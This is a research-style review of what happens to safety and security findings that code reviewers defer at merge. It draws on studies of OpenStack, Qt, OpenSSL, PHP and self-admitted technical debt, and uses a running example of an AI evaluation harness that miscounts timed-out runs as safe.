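# What happens to deferred safety findings after code review approves the merge

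## What is a deferred safety finding, and where does it go?

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to software before it becomes part of the shared code. The author submits the change as a pull request, a proposal to add the edited lines. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the author edits and replies, sometimes over several rounds, until a reviewer approves. Then someone merges the pull request, and everyone who works from the shared code gets the new lines.

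A finding is a weakness that a reviewer or an automatic checker points out in a proposed change. It is deferred if the author and reviewer agree that the weakness is real but agree to merge the change anyway and fix it later. A deferred finding is safety-relevant if the weakness could cause harm, open a security hole, or make a safety tool falsely report that there is no problem.

Suppose a team maintains an evaluation harness, a program that sends test prompts to an AI model, grades each answer as safe or unsafe, and reports the share that are safe. A programmer submits a pull request that makes the harness stop any run that takes too long. A reviewer notices that the harness counts every stopped run as a safe answer because no unsafe text came back. The programmer agrees, adds the comment "TODO: handle timeouts" to the code, gets approval, and merges the pull request.

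Suppose the team then runs 1,000 prompts. 200 time out, and 80 of the 800 that finish produce unsafe answers. The harness counts the timeouts as safe, so it reports 920 safe answers out of 1,000, or 92%. The rate among finished runs is 90%, and if every timed-out run would have produced an unsafe answer, the true rate is 72%. Worse, the score rises as more runs time out. With 400 timeouts and the same 10% rate of unsafe answers among the rest, the harness would report 94%.

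An ordinary bug tends to get noticed because a program crashes or a customer complains. In the timeout case nothing crashes, and the output is a number the team was hoping to see, which probably makes a later fix less likely. In *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in the Embedded Systems Industry*, Li, Soliman and colleagues (2022) interviewed 12 practitioners at a large software company about what makes them go back to a flaw they already know of. The practitioners named bugs that keep appearing in the same code, trouble that stakeholders notice, and flaws that block other work or repeatedly annoy the same developer. The timeout flaw has none of these effects. One interviewee's argument for leaving things alone applies here: "if it already works, why make it better?" Three interviewees said that high risk is a reason to act, but somebody has to see the risk first. The study covers twelve people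 at one firm, so their views suggest a mechanism but don't show how common it is.

The harness is a piece of AI safety tooling, meaning software that people use to test, monitor, filter or contain AI systems. Other examples are classifiers that flag harmful text and sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments where an AI agent can run code without touching other systems. No published study seems to have tracked deferred findings in such tooling from merge to fix, so the evidence comes from ordinary software.

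### Why approval and repair are separate events

According to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*, a reviewer on GitHub, the largest host of shared code, can comment, approve, or request changes. An approval "signals that the changes are ready to merge", but it doesn't certify that the author has dealt with every comment. Administrators can switch on a rule that blocks the merge while any conversation is open, but GitHub's *About protected branches* says the rule ensures only that someone has "addressed or acknowledged" each comment. To acknowledge a reviewer's objection, the person who opened the pull request can just click "Resolve conversation", as GitHub's *Commenting on a pull request* explains.

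GitHub's *New tools to discover and resolve pull request conversations (beta)* (2021) introduced the rule and reported that half of all review conversations were still unresolved at the merge. Many of those were presumably questions or matters of taste, so the figure doesn't measure unfixed weaknesses. But the worry behind the rule is real. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require All Conversations To Be Resolved Before Merge* recommends the rule and warns that important comments "may be forgotten or deliberately ignored".

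Google's in-house review tool works on a similar principle. *Critique*, by Sadowski, Kurnia and Rohlfs, explains that a reviewer's "looks good to me" means the change can be committed once its author has addressed the unresolved comments. The author can do that by changing the code, or by only replying and marking the comment "resolved". The reviewer may never check. *Critique* defends this as trust between colleagues, and it saves time when the two people work in different time zones. Google's *Speed of Code Reviews* recommends approval with comments still open, in certain situations, for the same reason. This is sensible for a misspelt variable name, but with the timeout finding it lets the author, who is most eager to finish, decide whether the weakness has been dealt with.

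Sometimes the reviewer proposes the deferral. In *An Empirical Study on Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Modern Code Review*, Kashiwa, Nishikawa and colleagues (2022) studied reviews from OpenStack, a platform for running cloud services, and Qt, a toolkit for building graphical applications. In one case, a reviewer asked the developer to add a code comment describing a flaw. The developer did so, and the change was merged without a fix. The team also came across nine reviews that ended with such a comment still in the code after a discussion of the remaining work. They interpreted these comments as a possible compromise to finish the review.

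### Deferred, accepted, dismissed or unanswered

A finding can go unfixed without being deferred. *Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2023) traces what developers did about each security comment it examined from four OpenStack and Qt projects, and its cases show a range of responses.

One developer deferred a warning about a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory), replying that the team would have to deal with it "in a future patch". In another case, the developers agreed in a chat discussion to delete a network card's record, knowing that a related action in another component might fail. Because they accepted that risk, nobody was obliged to fix it afterwards. A third developer dismissed a warning that a change probably needed extra access rules, answering "I don't think we need anything here". In 64 of the 161 cases that stayed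 unresolved, neither side gave any clear reason, and some of those findings may have had no answer at all.

An author could reply to the harness finding in the same ways. "I'll fix it next week" defers the finding, "Timeouts are rare, leave it" accepts the risk, and "a run with no answer did no harm, so safe is correct" dismisses the finding as wrong. The author could also merge without replying. In practice these categories overlap, because a deferred finding that nobody returns to becomes an accepted risk without anyone having decided on it.

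Published categories rarely match these distinctions. The most common reason that Yu and colleagues recorded, "not worth fixing the defect now", covers both flaws the developers thought harmless and flaws they meant to consider later. The researchers classed explicit promises of a future fix as "unknown", because checking them would have meant searching an unlimited number of later changes. That choice is understandable, but learning what happened to a deferred finding requires checking those later changes.

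GitHub's alerts about insecure third-party libraries come closer to a usable scheme. A user who dismisses an alert must pick one of five reasons, which are listed in Debian's *dependabot_alerts.go*, a source file for programs that exchange data with GitHub. "Tolerable risk" is acceptance. "Inaccurate" and "not used" are dismissals in the sense used above. A user who picks "fix started" or "no bandwidth" admits the problem and leaves the work for later, so these two are best read as deferrals, even though the button that records them is labelled "Dismiss". An unanswered alert stays open and needs no reason.

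### Four places a deferred finding can go

Chromium's *Respectful Changes*, a guide for contributors to Google's open-source browser project, gives authors three ways to answer a suggestion. They can adopt it, push back with more information, or defer it by writing a TODO with a bug number. Deferring it this way leaves a record in both the code and the tracker, while many deferrals leave a record in only one of them.

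A comment in the code is the quickest record to write. Programmers call a shortcut technical debt when it saves time now but creates extra work later. *Potential Technical Debt and Its Resolution in Code Reviews* (2022) calls this debt *potential* during review, when the author can still fix the shortcut before the merge. When developers acknowledge such a shortcut or flaw in writing, most often in a comment marked TODO or FIXME, researchers call it self-admitted technical debt, or SATD. The timeout comment is a typical example. It sits beside the faulty line and may outlast other records. One engineer whom Li and colleagues interviewed had code older than the company's current issue tracker. But another said that people see a comment "only if you run into that", and a team lead said that debt in comments was not on his desk.

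An issue in a tracker is an entry in the team's shared task list, usually with a status and often with an owner and a priority. GitHub recommends this route for feedback that goes beyond the pull request, and advises in GitHub's *Resolving reviews* that the new issue link back to the original comment. Team leads can see issues and plan around them, which is why six of the twelve interviewees expected debt recorded there to get fixed eventually. Others were less sure. One admitted to losing sight of items as the backlog, the list of everything still open, grew too long. Trackers and code comments also overlap less than one might expect. *Beyond the Code* (2020), a study of debt that developers record in trackers, found that *Beyond the Code* (2020)

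Only 29% of the issues in one paper's sample had a matching code comment, so counting TODOs misses most of the debt that teams keep in their trackers.

The author may instead promise a later pull request. In Tidyverse's *Handling pushback*, the maintainers of the tidyverse, a family of data-analysis packages for the R language, say that some developers write the follow-up at once. If they don't, it usually never happens, because the clean-up gets lost under other work. The maintainers base this on experience, not measurement. They advise reviewers to insist on the repair before the merge, unless the pull request has merely exposed an unrelated bug, in which case they want an issue with a reproducible example. The pull request itself introduced the timeout flaw, so by their rule the reviewer should have insisted on a fix before the merge.

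Finally, the finding may stay only in the closed review thread. The record still exists, and at Google anyone can browse the old comments on most files, as Sadowski and colleagues note. But a developer who doesn't know about the timeout problem has no reason to look there. Google's *How to handle reviewer comments* says that a reply in the review tool "doesn't help future code readers", whereas clearer code or a code comment does.

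### Removed, closed and resolved

A comment is removed when it is no longer in the code, and an issue is closed when someone marks it as finished. Either can happen without a repair, but a finding is resolved only when the weakness is gone. Studies often measure removal or closure because a program can detect them.

A colleague might rewrite the harness's grading function and delete the old block, including its TODO, while the new version still counts timeouts as safe. The score would be as wrong as before, with no comment to flag it. Accidental removals are common. Li and colleagues cite earlier work by Zampetti and colleagues, which found that 20% to 50% of SATD comments in five open-source projects were removed accidentally. Some of those removals will also have deleted the faulty code, so the figure doesn't measure how many flaws survived.

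GitHub's library alerts also show how a finding can be closed without repair. A user who has no time for an upgrade can dismiss the alert, which takes it off the open list but leaves the insecure library in place. According to GitHub's *Viewing and updating Dependabot alerts*, users can reopen a dismissed alert but not one that they have fixed. Some organisations require a second person to approve the dismissal. A sample request in GitHub's *Alert dismissal requests* gives the reason "No bandwidth to fix this right now", and the reviewer rejects it.

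A count of TODOs can also include findings that someone has already fixed. A developer might change the harness to report timeouts separately and forget to delete the TODO. Kashiwa and colleagues mention that an earlier classification of SATD had a category for such leftover comments.

Here, the resolution rate is the share of deferred findings whose weakness someone fixes within a stated time. On a review page, "resolved" can mean only that someone clicked a button. Yu and colleagues also count a defect as resolved if the author abandoned the whole change, which makes sense for their purpose because the insecure code was never merged. But an abandoned change can't produce a deferred finding, so their share of resolved defects is not a resolution rate in this sense.

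### Counting the findings that are still open

When a study ends, some findings will still be open. Leaving them out makes repair look faster than it is, because the findings that take longest to fix are the most likely to be missing.

In an invented example, a team deferred six findings and fixed three of them, after 2, 5 and 8 months. The other three were still open when the study ended, and because they came from different merges, the researchers had watched them for 3, 10 and 12 months. The median time to repair among the fixed findings is 5 months, but that figure omits what the researchers know about the open ones. For example, the finding that had been open for 12 months has a lifetime of more than 12 months. Statisticians call such an observation right-censored because they know the lifetime exceeds some value, but not by how much.

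The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. At each repair it takes the share of findings, among those still open and under observation, that stay open, and multiplies these shares together:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ), over all repair times tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of findings fixed at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number open and under observation just before it. At month 2 the team fixes one of six findings, so the estimated share still open is 5/6. One finding leaves the study at month 3, so four are under observation when the team fixes another at month 5, and the estimate falls to 5/6 × 3/4, or about 63%. At month 8 the team fixes one of the remaining three, and the estimate falls to about 42%. This is the first time it drops below half, so the median survival is 8 months, compared with 5 months when only the fixed findings are counted.

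The method assumes that findings which drop out of view early had the same chance of surviving as the rest. If the estimated share surviving never falls to half, the study can report only that the median exceeds the period observed. The results also depend on which event ends a lifetime. In a study of comments, that event is removal, so if a rewrite deletes the timeout TODO after three months, the data will show a lifetime of three months even though the harness still counts timeouts as safe.

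## How often does a safety concern survive approval unfixed?

Two teams of researchers have read old code reviews to see what happened to the security concerns raised in them. In both studies, probably between 30% and 40% of the concerns in changes that merged were still unfixed when the change merged. The overall shares of concerns that went unfixed differ more, at about 30% in one study and 15% in the other, mostly because the teams counted different things.

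### OpenStack and Qt

Yu and colleagues collected 432,585 code review comments written between January 2017 and June 2022 on two OpenStack projects and two Qt projects. They searched these for 122 keywords, such as "overflow", "deadlock" and "race", and read the 20,995 matching comments. They found 614 that identified a security defect. Developers had raised 75 of those defects themselves, so the analysis covers the 539 raised by reviewers.

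"Security" is a broad label here. Of the 539 defects, 39% are race conditions, in which the outcome depends on which of two operations finishes first, and 23% are crashes. Many teams would file these as ordinary reliability bugs.

The researchers then read each discussion and the later versions of the change. Developers had resolved 355 of the defects (65.9%) and left 161 unresolved (29.9%). For the other 23 (about 4%), the developer had promised a fix in a later change, and the researchers didn't trace those fixes.

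The 29.9% includes cases where nobody asked for a repair. In 39 of the 539 cases, the reviewer advised the developer to ignore the defect, and in 36 of those the developer did. Without those 39 cases, 125 of 500 defects (25%) went unresolved. Another 22 had only a promise of a fix, which left the weakness in the code when it was merged, so 147 of 500 (29%) is the better figure for defects still unfixed at merge.

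Excluding defects in abandoned changes, which count as resolved here, raises the figure further. Yu and colleagues don't report how many there were, but about 20% of the 156,372 reviews that Kashiwa and colleagues collected from the same two communities had not ended in a merge. If the same share applied here, 100 of the 500 defects would be in changes that never merged, and the 147 unfixed ones would make up 37% of the remaining 400. The figure would be 33% if 10% were abandoned and 42% if 30% were. These estimates are rough, because changes with a security defect may well be abandoned more often than average.

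### The reasons developers gave

Developers or reviewers gave a reason in 97 of the 161 unresolved cases. Of those 97, 44 fall into the broad category "not worth fixing now", including some where the fix would have taken too much work. One Qt developer refused to fix a piece of example code because it would mean having to "write tons of code obscuring the real example".

Disagreement between developer and reviewer accounts for 33 cases. In 11 more, nobody had a good solution. For instance, a Qt Creator reviewer suggested a check that would prevent one crash but expected the program to crash somewhere else eventually. Six defects were outside the scope of the change, usually because they predated it. In two cases, the developers thought users should make the right choices themselves.

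Only one developer said there was no time for the work. That is surprisingly few, but developers may be reluctant to give that reason in a public review. "Not worth fixing now" can easily mean "I don't have time", and lack of time could also explain some of the 64 cases with no stated reason.

The clearest examples of deferral in the strict sense are the 23 promises and the 6 out-of-scope defects, which make up about 5% of the 539 cases. The share would be 14% if all 44 of the "not worth fixing now" cases were also deferrals, and 25% if the 64 unexplained cases were too. The range is wide mainly because so many people left no explanation, which is why Yu and colleagues recommend that developers write down their reasons and schedule the repairs they intend to make.

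### Comments that come with a fix

Developers resolved 204 of 251 defects (81.3%) when the reviewer proposed a specific solution, but 125 of 210 (59.5%) when the reviewer only pointed out the defect. In the harness example, the reviewer could write only "this counts timeouts as safe", or could also tell the author most of what to change by adding "report stopped runs separately and leave them out of the total".

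In another 39 comments, reviewers demanded a fix without saying how to make it, as in "You'll need to fix it otherwise the commit won't integrate." Developers resolved 24 of those defects, or 61.5%, hardly more than when the reviewer demanded nothing. Demanding a fix without explaining how may make little difference, but with only 39 cases the true rate could be from about 46% to 75%.

Yu and colleagues suspect that guidance from reviewers is crucial to the fix rate. Guidance plausibly helps because it saves the code's author work, but reviewers can propose a solution only if they know one, which is more likely when the defect is easy to fix. Developers resolved 80% of resource leaks, in which a program fails to release memory or files it no longer needs, and about half of the repairs simply added the missing release step. They resolved only 4 of 11 deadlocks, in which parts of a program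 wait for each other forever. Some of the gap between 59.5% and 81.3% must come from this difference in difficulty.

If the proposed solutions accounted for the whole gap, and reviewers had also proposed one in the 210 cases where they only pointed out the defect, developers would have resolved about 46 more defects. That would have raised the share resolved among the 500 from 71% to 80%. The real gain would probably be smaller. Comparing the two kinds of comment within a single type of defect would help estimate how much smaller, but Yu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

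### OpenSSL and PHP

Charoenwet, Thongtanunam and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Secure Code Reviews*, studied OpenSSL, an encryption library, and PHP, a programming language for web applications. They ranked 135,560 review comments by how closely each resembled the descriptions in a standard catalogue of coding weaknesses, and read down the ranking until they met 50 irrelevant comments in a row. They counted comments about the same kind of weakness in the same pull request as one concern, which gave them 188 concerns from OpenSSL and 121 from PHP whose outcomes they could follow.

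The article's text swaps the two projects' percentages in places and gives 4 out of 8 as 78%, so the table below uses the raw counts.

| What happened to the concern | OpenSSL | of which merged | PHP | of which merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author fixed it in the same pull request | 70 | 70 | 45 | 45 |
| Author tried to fix it, but the pull request failed | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| People agreed to fix it elsewhere | 20 | 11 | 22 | 12 |
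| People couldn't agree on a solution | 36 | 16 | 22 | 7 |
| People concluded it was a false concern | 25 | not given | 10 | not given |
| People accepted it as a design choice | 24 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| Nobody responded, or it was out of context | 5 | not given | 11 | not given |
| Total | 188 | | 121 | |

Developers and reviewers agreed to fix 42 of these concerns in a separate pull request. Charoenwet and colleagues write that about half of the 42 "were eventually merged", which almost certainly means that the original pull request merged with the weakness still in it. The phrase could also mean that the promised fix merged later, but they use the same phrase for pull requests that merged while people were still arguing about a concern, and they say they couldn't confirm whether developers had fixed all 42 concerns as promised.

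In one OpenSSL review, a reviewer spotted a stale pointer (a memory address that no longer leads to valid data) and suggested a fix. The developer answered, "I'll prepare a pull request (but not right away)". Between them, this study and the one by Yu and colleagues found 65 promises to fix a security weakness later, 23 of them in Yu's study, but neither counted how many developers kept.

Another 58 concerns ended without agreement on a solution, and in 23 of these cases the code was merged with no evidence that anyone had addressed the concern. In one OpenSSL case, the reviewers and the developer agreed that a concern about checking certificates was valid but had several different ideas about what to do, and the pull request was merged unchanged. This seems a particularly bad way for a weakness to survive, because nobody has decided to accept the risk or taken on the repair.

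Overwork might contribute to such cases. In OpenSSL, 54% of the reviewers in these unresolved discussions had reviewed more than 100 pull requests, compared with 17% in PHP. But the researchers give no matching figure for discussions that ended well, and busy reviewers take part in discussions of every kind, so the link to overwork is still a guess.

In total, 27 of the 188 OpenSSL concerns (14%) and 19 of the 121 PHP concerns (16%) entered the shared code unfixed, or 15% overall. These figures include both open disagreements and promised fixes. Charoenwet and colleagues highlight a lower range, 6% to 9%, because they count only the disagreements as alarming. This section also counts the promised fixes because those weaknesses were still in the code when it was merged.

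### Why 15% and 29% are closer than they look

Some of the gap comes from how accepted risks are counted. In OpenSSL and PHP, people accepted 32 concerns as design choices, for example because a fix would have slowed the program down, and the code was merged in 25 of those cases. Yu and colleagues count similar decisions as unresolved. Adding those 25 raises the OpenSSL and PHP total from 46 to 71 of 309, or 23%.

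False alarms probably explain some of the unfixed concerns. Charoenwet and colleagues put 35 concerns in a separate group because the discussion showed there was no real problem. In OpenStack and Qt, some developers also said the defect didn't exist, but those cases stayed in the unresolved group as disagreements.

Both rates also include concerns from pull requests that never merged, where the weakness could not survive. For OpenSSL and PHP, the table's counts are enough to exclude these. Developers fixed 115 concerns before the merge and left 46 unfixed with a promise or an open disagreement, so 29% of these 161 concerns survived the merge. Including accepted design choices raises the share to 71 of 186, or 38%. The comparable estimate for OpenStack and Qt was 37%. The match is partly luck, because that estimate depends on a guess about abandoned changes, but the two studies' results no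 longer seem to conflict.

Developers don't obviously address security concerns more often than other review comments. Charoenwet and colleagues cite earlier work by Beller and colleagues in which developers neglected 7% to 35% of review comments in general. The comparison is loose because the definitions differ.

All of these rates depend on which concerns the researchers found. Before their main search, Charoenwet and colleagues read 400 random comments from each project, and 151 of the 800 (19%) mentioned a coding weakness. The main search found 330 suitable comments among 135,560, or about 0.2%. Even if the team used a looser standard for the random sample, the search must have missed most of the concerns. The concerns it found were worded most like the catalogue. Reviewers who describe a weakness so clearly may also be better at getting it fixed, in which case the true survival rate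 would be higher than these figures.

These counts cover only deferred findings, so they leave out weaknesses that no reviewer notices, and a low survival rate isn't evidence that a team's code is safe. Braz and Bacchelli (2022), in *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, surveyed 182 people and asked what kinds of issue they look for in reviews. Only 9 mentioned security, but once the survey had brought the subject up, 111 said that they always consider it.

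### Asking for a code comment instead of a repair

Kashiwa and colleagues show that some deferrals enter the code during review. In the OpenStack and Qt reviews they studied, a detection tool found 41,082 new comments that looked like self-admitted technical debt. Patch authors added 48% of the OpenStack comments and 28% of the Qt comments after the review had begun. Some may have noticed the flaw themselves while revising, and others were responding to a reviewer.

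To estimate how many comments reviewers had asked for, the researchers read 375 of those that authors had added during review. After they discarded 73 that didn't describe any technical debt, 302 remained, of which authors had written 60 (20%) because a reviewer asked. The share was 25% in OpenStack and 8% in Qt. Scaled up to the full set, this suggests that reviewers requested roughly 2,500 comments.

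Few of these would be safety-relevant findings. Only 45 of the 302 comments were warnings about an existing or possible future bug, and the largest group marked places for future work. Some comments were also gone before the merge, because authors had used them to ask reviewers a question or to flag unfinished code. So the 20% shows that reviewers do ask for a note, sometimes in place of a repair, but it isn't the rate of deferred safety findings.

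A comment admitting technical debt doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle to merging. In OpenStack, 68% of reviews with at least one such comment ended in a merge, compared with 75% of the others. The figures for Qt were 80% and 86%. Even this small difference may have other causes, such as worse code. The researchers read 374 reviews with debt comments and found only seven in which the comment was the reason for a rejection.

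### Concerns that get no answer

Some pull request authors ignore review comments altogether. In *An Empirical Study of Overlooked Code Review Comments in OSS Projects*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 760 pull requests from 80 Java projects on GitHub and found that 92 of 2,104 comments called for a response but got neither a reply nor a code change. These comments were spread over 57 pull requests, or 7.5% of the sample.

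This rate is much lower than those above, mainly because it excludes any comment that received a reply. An author who wrote "I'll fix it next week" and then forgot would count as having responded. The sample also covers comments on every subject. Only 7 of the 92 pointed out a problem in the code, and the rest were mostly suggestions, questions and administrative notes.

Projects did not accept 39 of the 57 pull requests with ignored comments, so the code in them never had a chance to cause trouble. The other 18, or 2.4% of the sample, merged with an ignored comment. Reviewers had posted 35 of the 92 ignored comments more than a month after the pull request was opened, by which time some authors had probably lost interest. Li, Zhang and colleagues asked the pull request authors why they hadn't responded, but had received no replies after two months and a reminder.

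In OpenSSL and PHP, people discussed most of the surviving concerns before merging the code without a fix. Concerns that nobody answered can still be harmful, since one ignored warning can matter more than fifty ignored suggestions.

### Newer evidence

Both security samples end in 2022, and no later study seems to have repeated the counts for human reviewers. Some newer work is relevant to how far those counts can be trusted.

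Some defects counted as fixed may remain in the code. Charoenwet and colleagues call a concern successfully fixed if the author changed the code and the reviewers then let the pull request merge. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, argues that this kind of evidence is too weak. A repair may cover only the reviewer's example. In the harness, for instance, an author might report timeouts separately but still count crashed runs as safe. A later edit elsewhere in the program can also bring the weakness back.

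Alenezi tested this on artificial revision histories containing 441 concerns. One simple rule treated a concern as resolved once someone had changed the line under the comment. It was wrong in 73% of the cases where the concern was still present. Because the histories are artificial, this result can't show how often the mistake happens in real projects. Yu and colleagues also checked the code itself, so their count is less prone to the mistake. Still, such errors would mostly make the survival rates above too low.

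Finding a merged pull request for a promised fix wouldn't show that the problem was fixed either. *Merged, but Did It Fix the Issue?* (2026) examined 536 GitHub issues linked to at least one merged pull request, and for 60 of them (11%), none of the merged pull requests fixed the issue. Checking whether the 65 promises were kept would therefore require reading the code.

Developers also put off suggestions from AI reviewers. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) has a category for suggestions that developers defer to a future pull request. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers marked 21% of an AI reviewer's comments on merged pull requests "Won't Fix".

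In *Following Dragons*, Luu, Pasdar and colleagues (2026) followed up on 117 of the security-related PHP review comments to check whether the code that had worried reviewers still contained bugs. They used fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to the software under test and watches for failures. A researcher was able to match 37 of the comments to particular functions and added hints there so that the fuzzer would spend more time on the behaviour that had worried the reviewer.

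On the old versions of PHP, fuzzing with the hints found 31 distinct crashes in 24-hour runs, while ordinary fuzzing found 7. Only 2 of the 31 crashing inputs still crashed the latest release. Luu and colleagues point out that some of the other bugs may still be there, because other changes to the code can stop an old input from reaching them. They moved the hints to the current version and ran the fuzzer for four months, and it found 41 previously unreported bugs. PHP's maintainers confirmed all of them and had fixed 27 by the time the researchers wrote up the results.

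One of the bugs was in fibers, a feature that lets a program pause one task and resume it later. In 2021, developers reviewing the feature argued about how to stop a fiber from overrunning its stack, the block of memory set aside for its function calls. The researchers found that a malformed stack-size setting, such as "9690x-D", could cause such an overrun and crash PHP, a bug that several years of continuous fuzzing had missed.

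The 41 bugs suggest that a reviewer's concern can still help locate bugs years after the merge, even if everyone involved has forgotten the discussion. They don't prove that developers had deferred 41 known weaknesses, because the bugs were new to the maintainers and a bug near an old comment may not be the one the reviewer had in mind. Ordinary fuzzing might also have found some of the 41, since there was no matching four-month run without the hints.

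## What happens to findings left as comments in the code?

In the open-source projects researchers have followed, developers deleted between 25% and 90% of the comments that admitted a flaw. They seem to have repaired far fewer of the flaws, perhaps 15% to 25%, because a comment often disappears when someone deletes or rewrites the surrounding code for an unrelated reason.

This research covers all kinds of self-admitted technical debt, and the timeout TODO in the harness is not a typical case. *A Survey of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (Sierra, Shihab and Kamei, 2019) describes a hand-sorted set of 33,093 comments, of which 2,457 admitted debt. Defects, missing documentation and missing tests together accounted for less than 10% of those 2,457. Most of the rest concerned designs that needed improvement or features that were unfinished. Developers may treat a known defect more urgently than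 untidy code, but the removal studies don't report the two separately.

### How many comments disappear

Potdar and Shihab, who introduced the term self-admitted technical debt, read 101,762 comments from four large projects and listed 62 phrases that signal an admission, such as "fixme", "hack" and "probably a bug". *FIXME*, a study of debt in database code by Muse, Nagy and colleagues (2022), reports that developers later removed between 26.3% and 63.5% of the comments, depending on the project. Sierra and colleagues add that most were gone by the next release, which presumably describes only the comments that developers removed, since one project kept 74% of its comments. If so, a TODO that survives its first release has a good chance of staying.

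Bavota and Russo ran a similar study on 159 projects from the Apache and Eclipse families. Sierra and colleagues report that 57% of the comments disappeared, after an average of more than 1,000 commits (recorded changes to the code). The total kept growing because developers added new comments faster than they removed old ones. Bavota and Russo also read a sample of the comments the phrase list had picked out, and more than 25% of the sample wasn't technical debt.

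Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues found removal rates from 40.5% to 90.6% in five Java projects (*An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*). Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018) reused this dataset in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, but excluded duplicates and inconsistent entries. Of the remaining 3,727 comments, 2,243 (60%) were recorded as removed. The lowest rate fell to 31% and the highest to 85%.

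Comments are usually removed by the people who wrote them. This was true of 63% of removed comments in Bavota and Russo's projects and an average of 54.5% in those of Maldonado and colleagues, who also found that comments last longer when somebody else removes them. A TODO therefore works partly as a reminder to its author, and it probably becomes much less effective when that person changes teams.

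### How a study decides that a comment has gone

Nobody logs the removal of a TODO comment, so researchers reconstruct it from the version history, which stores every change to every file. A program picks out comments that look like admissions of unfinished work, using a phrase list or a classifier trained on hand-labelled examples, then looks for the commit that removed each one.

Removed comments can be hard to identify because a comment recorded as removed may only have been reworded or moved. Zampetti and colleagues examined 1,983 recorded removals of comments that belonged to a particular method, a named block of code that does one job. In 292 cases (15%), the comment was still in the code. Developers had reworded it in 224 cases, moved it in 45, and renamed the file containing it in 23. A program that compares exact text would record a removal when "TODO improve it" was changed to "TODO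 need to be improved".

The measured removal rate also depends on how long researchers track the comments. Suppose every team removed half of its remaining TODOs each year. A study that followed each comment for six months would find that 29% had been removed, while one that followed each for three years would find 88%. Most studies combine old and new comments in one percentage, so a project that has recently added many TODOs looks more negligent than it is. Studies that compare only released versions also miss comments added and removed between releases.

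Teams surely differ in their habits too, but the published rates don't separate habits from these effects, so the gap between 31% and 85% doesn't show which projects are more conscientious.

Survival times have also been copied carelessly. Maldonado and colleagues report a median of about 18 to 172 days, depending on the project. Muse and colleagues, summarising the same work, appear to have swapped the median and the average, giving 82 to 613 days as the median and 18 to 173 days as the average. The average is far above the median because a few comments stay for more than ten years.

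Even the correct medians probably understate how long comments stay in the code. Sierra and colleagues describe them as the time a comment remains "before being removed", which suggests that the medians exclude comments still in place. If only 60% of comments are ever removed, half of all comments are gone only after five-sixths of that 60% have been removed, which takes longer than the median for removed comments. In a project that removed 31%, the share remaining may never have fallen to half during the study.

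### Removed without a repair

Zampetti and colleagues excluded the 292 false alarms and checked what had happened to the code in the other 1,691 cases. In the table, "deleted" means that the comment disappeared along with its whole method or class (a unit that groups methods). The first column of figures comes from the cleaned dataset before this check.

| Project | Comments removed | Removals checked | Code deleted | Code unchanged | Code changed |
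|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 68% | 638 | 165 (26%) | 109 (17%) | 364 (57%) |
| Gerrit | 59% | 71 | 23 (32%) | 3 (4%) | 45 (63%) |
| Hadoop | 31% | 237 | 102 (43%) | 13 (5%) | 122 (51%) |
| Log4j | 85% | 63 | 38 (60%) | 1 (2%) | 24 (38%) |
| Tomcat | 74% | 682 | 408 (60%) | 50 (7%) | 224 (33%) |
| All five | 60% | 1,691 | 736 (44%) | 176 (10%) | 779 (46%) |

The 736 deletions are the removals that Zampetti and colleagues call accidental. The per-project counts work out to 26% to 60%, not the 20% to 50% in their abstract.

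Developers removed the largest share of comments in Log4j, but mostly because they deleted the code the comments referred to. After allowing for false alarms, developers changed the code while removing the comment for about 22% of Log4j's comments and 33% of Camel's. Removal rates alone would therefore make Log4j look better than Camel at fixing the problems described in its comments.

In the 176 cases with unchanged code, sometimes the flaw was already gone and sometimes a developer had decided to accept it. One Tomcat developer deleted a TODO about a missing feature with the message "Remove completed TODOs", and the researchers found an earlier commit that had probably added the feature. Another Tomcat developer dropped a request for a feature because adding it would have made the code "messy". A Gerrit developer removed a comment asking for a better sort order after deciding that the existing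 order was reasonable.

A change to the code isn't proof of a repair either. In 339 of the 779 cases, the developer had rewritten more than half of the method, and a comment can easily get lost in a rewrite that large. The researchers read 148 removals in which someone had edited a condition, such as an "if" test, and judged the edit relevant to the comment in 106. In the other 42, another change in the same commit may have fixed the flaw, or the flaw may have remained.

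Commit messages seldom show whether a team fixed an old finding. Zampetti and colleagues used a text-similarity score to find messages that resembled the deleted comment, then read the 148 closest pairs. In 131 of them, the message referred to the removal at least indirectly, which is about 8% of all 1,691 removals. The screening will have missed some messages that described the work in different words, but anyone checking for a fix will still usually have to read the code.

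Developers' own accounts differ from this record. In a survey by Maldonado and colleagues, they said they mostly remove such comments while fixing bugs or adding features, but Zampetti and colleagues could link fewer than 5% of the commits that removed them to a bug fix. Only 14 developers answered the survey, and many bug fixes carry no label, so the truth may lie between the two.

Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019), in *Wait For It*, drew 335 comment removals at random from the same five projects and had two people read each one. In 30 cases the developer had only edited the comment, and in 19 the comment had never described any debt. Of the remaining 286 removals, 120 (42%) came with a fix for the problem and 166 (58%) did not. With a sample of this size, the true share of fixes could be anywhere from about 36% to 48%.

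Comments that asked for clarification, such as "TODO why zero?", fared worst, with developers simply deleting 33 of 43. Reviewers often express doubts as questions like this, and a programmer who doesn't know the answer can delete the question without noticing that it pointed to a weakness. Only 4% of the comments in the sample described an outright bug, too few to show whether developers fix known bugs more reliably than other debt.

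### Does deleting the code delete the weakness?

Zampetti and colleagues call a removal accidental because the developer probably wasn't trying to address the comment. Even so, the weakness may be gone too. In the harness example, if the team retired the harness, the harness would no longer produce inflated scores.

Deleting code can be the intended repair. In Camel, certain lookup methods "could possibly be removed", according to a comment, and a developer later removed them and mentioned it in the commit message. The researchers read the commit messages for some of the comment removals. Ten of those removals came with a deleted method, and five of the ten were related in some way to the comment.

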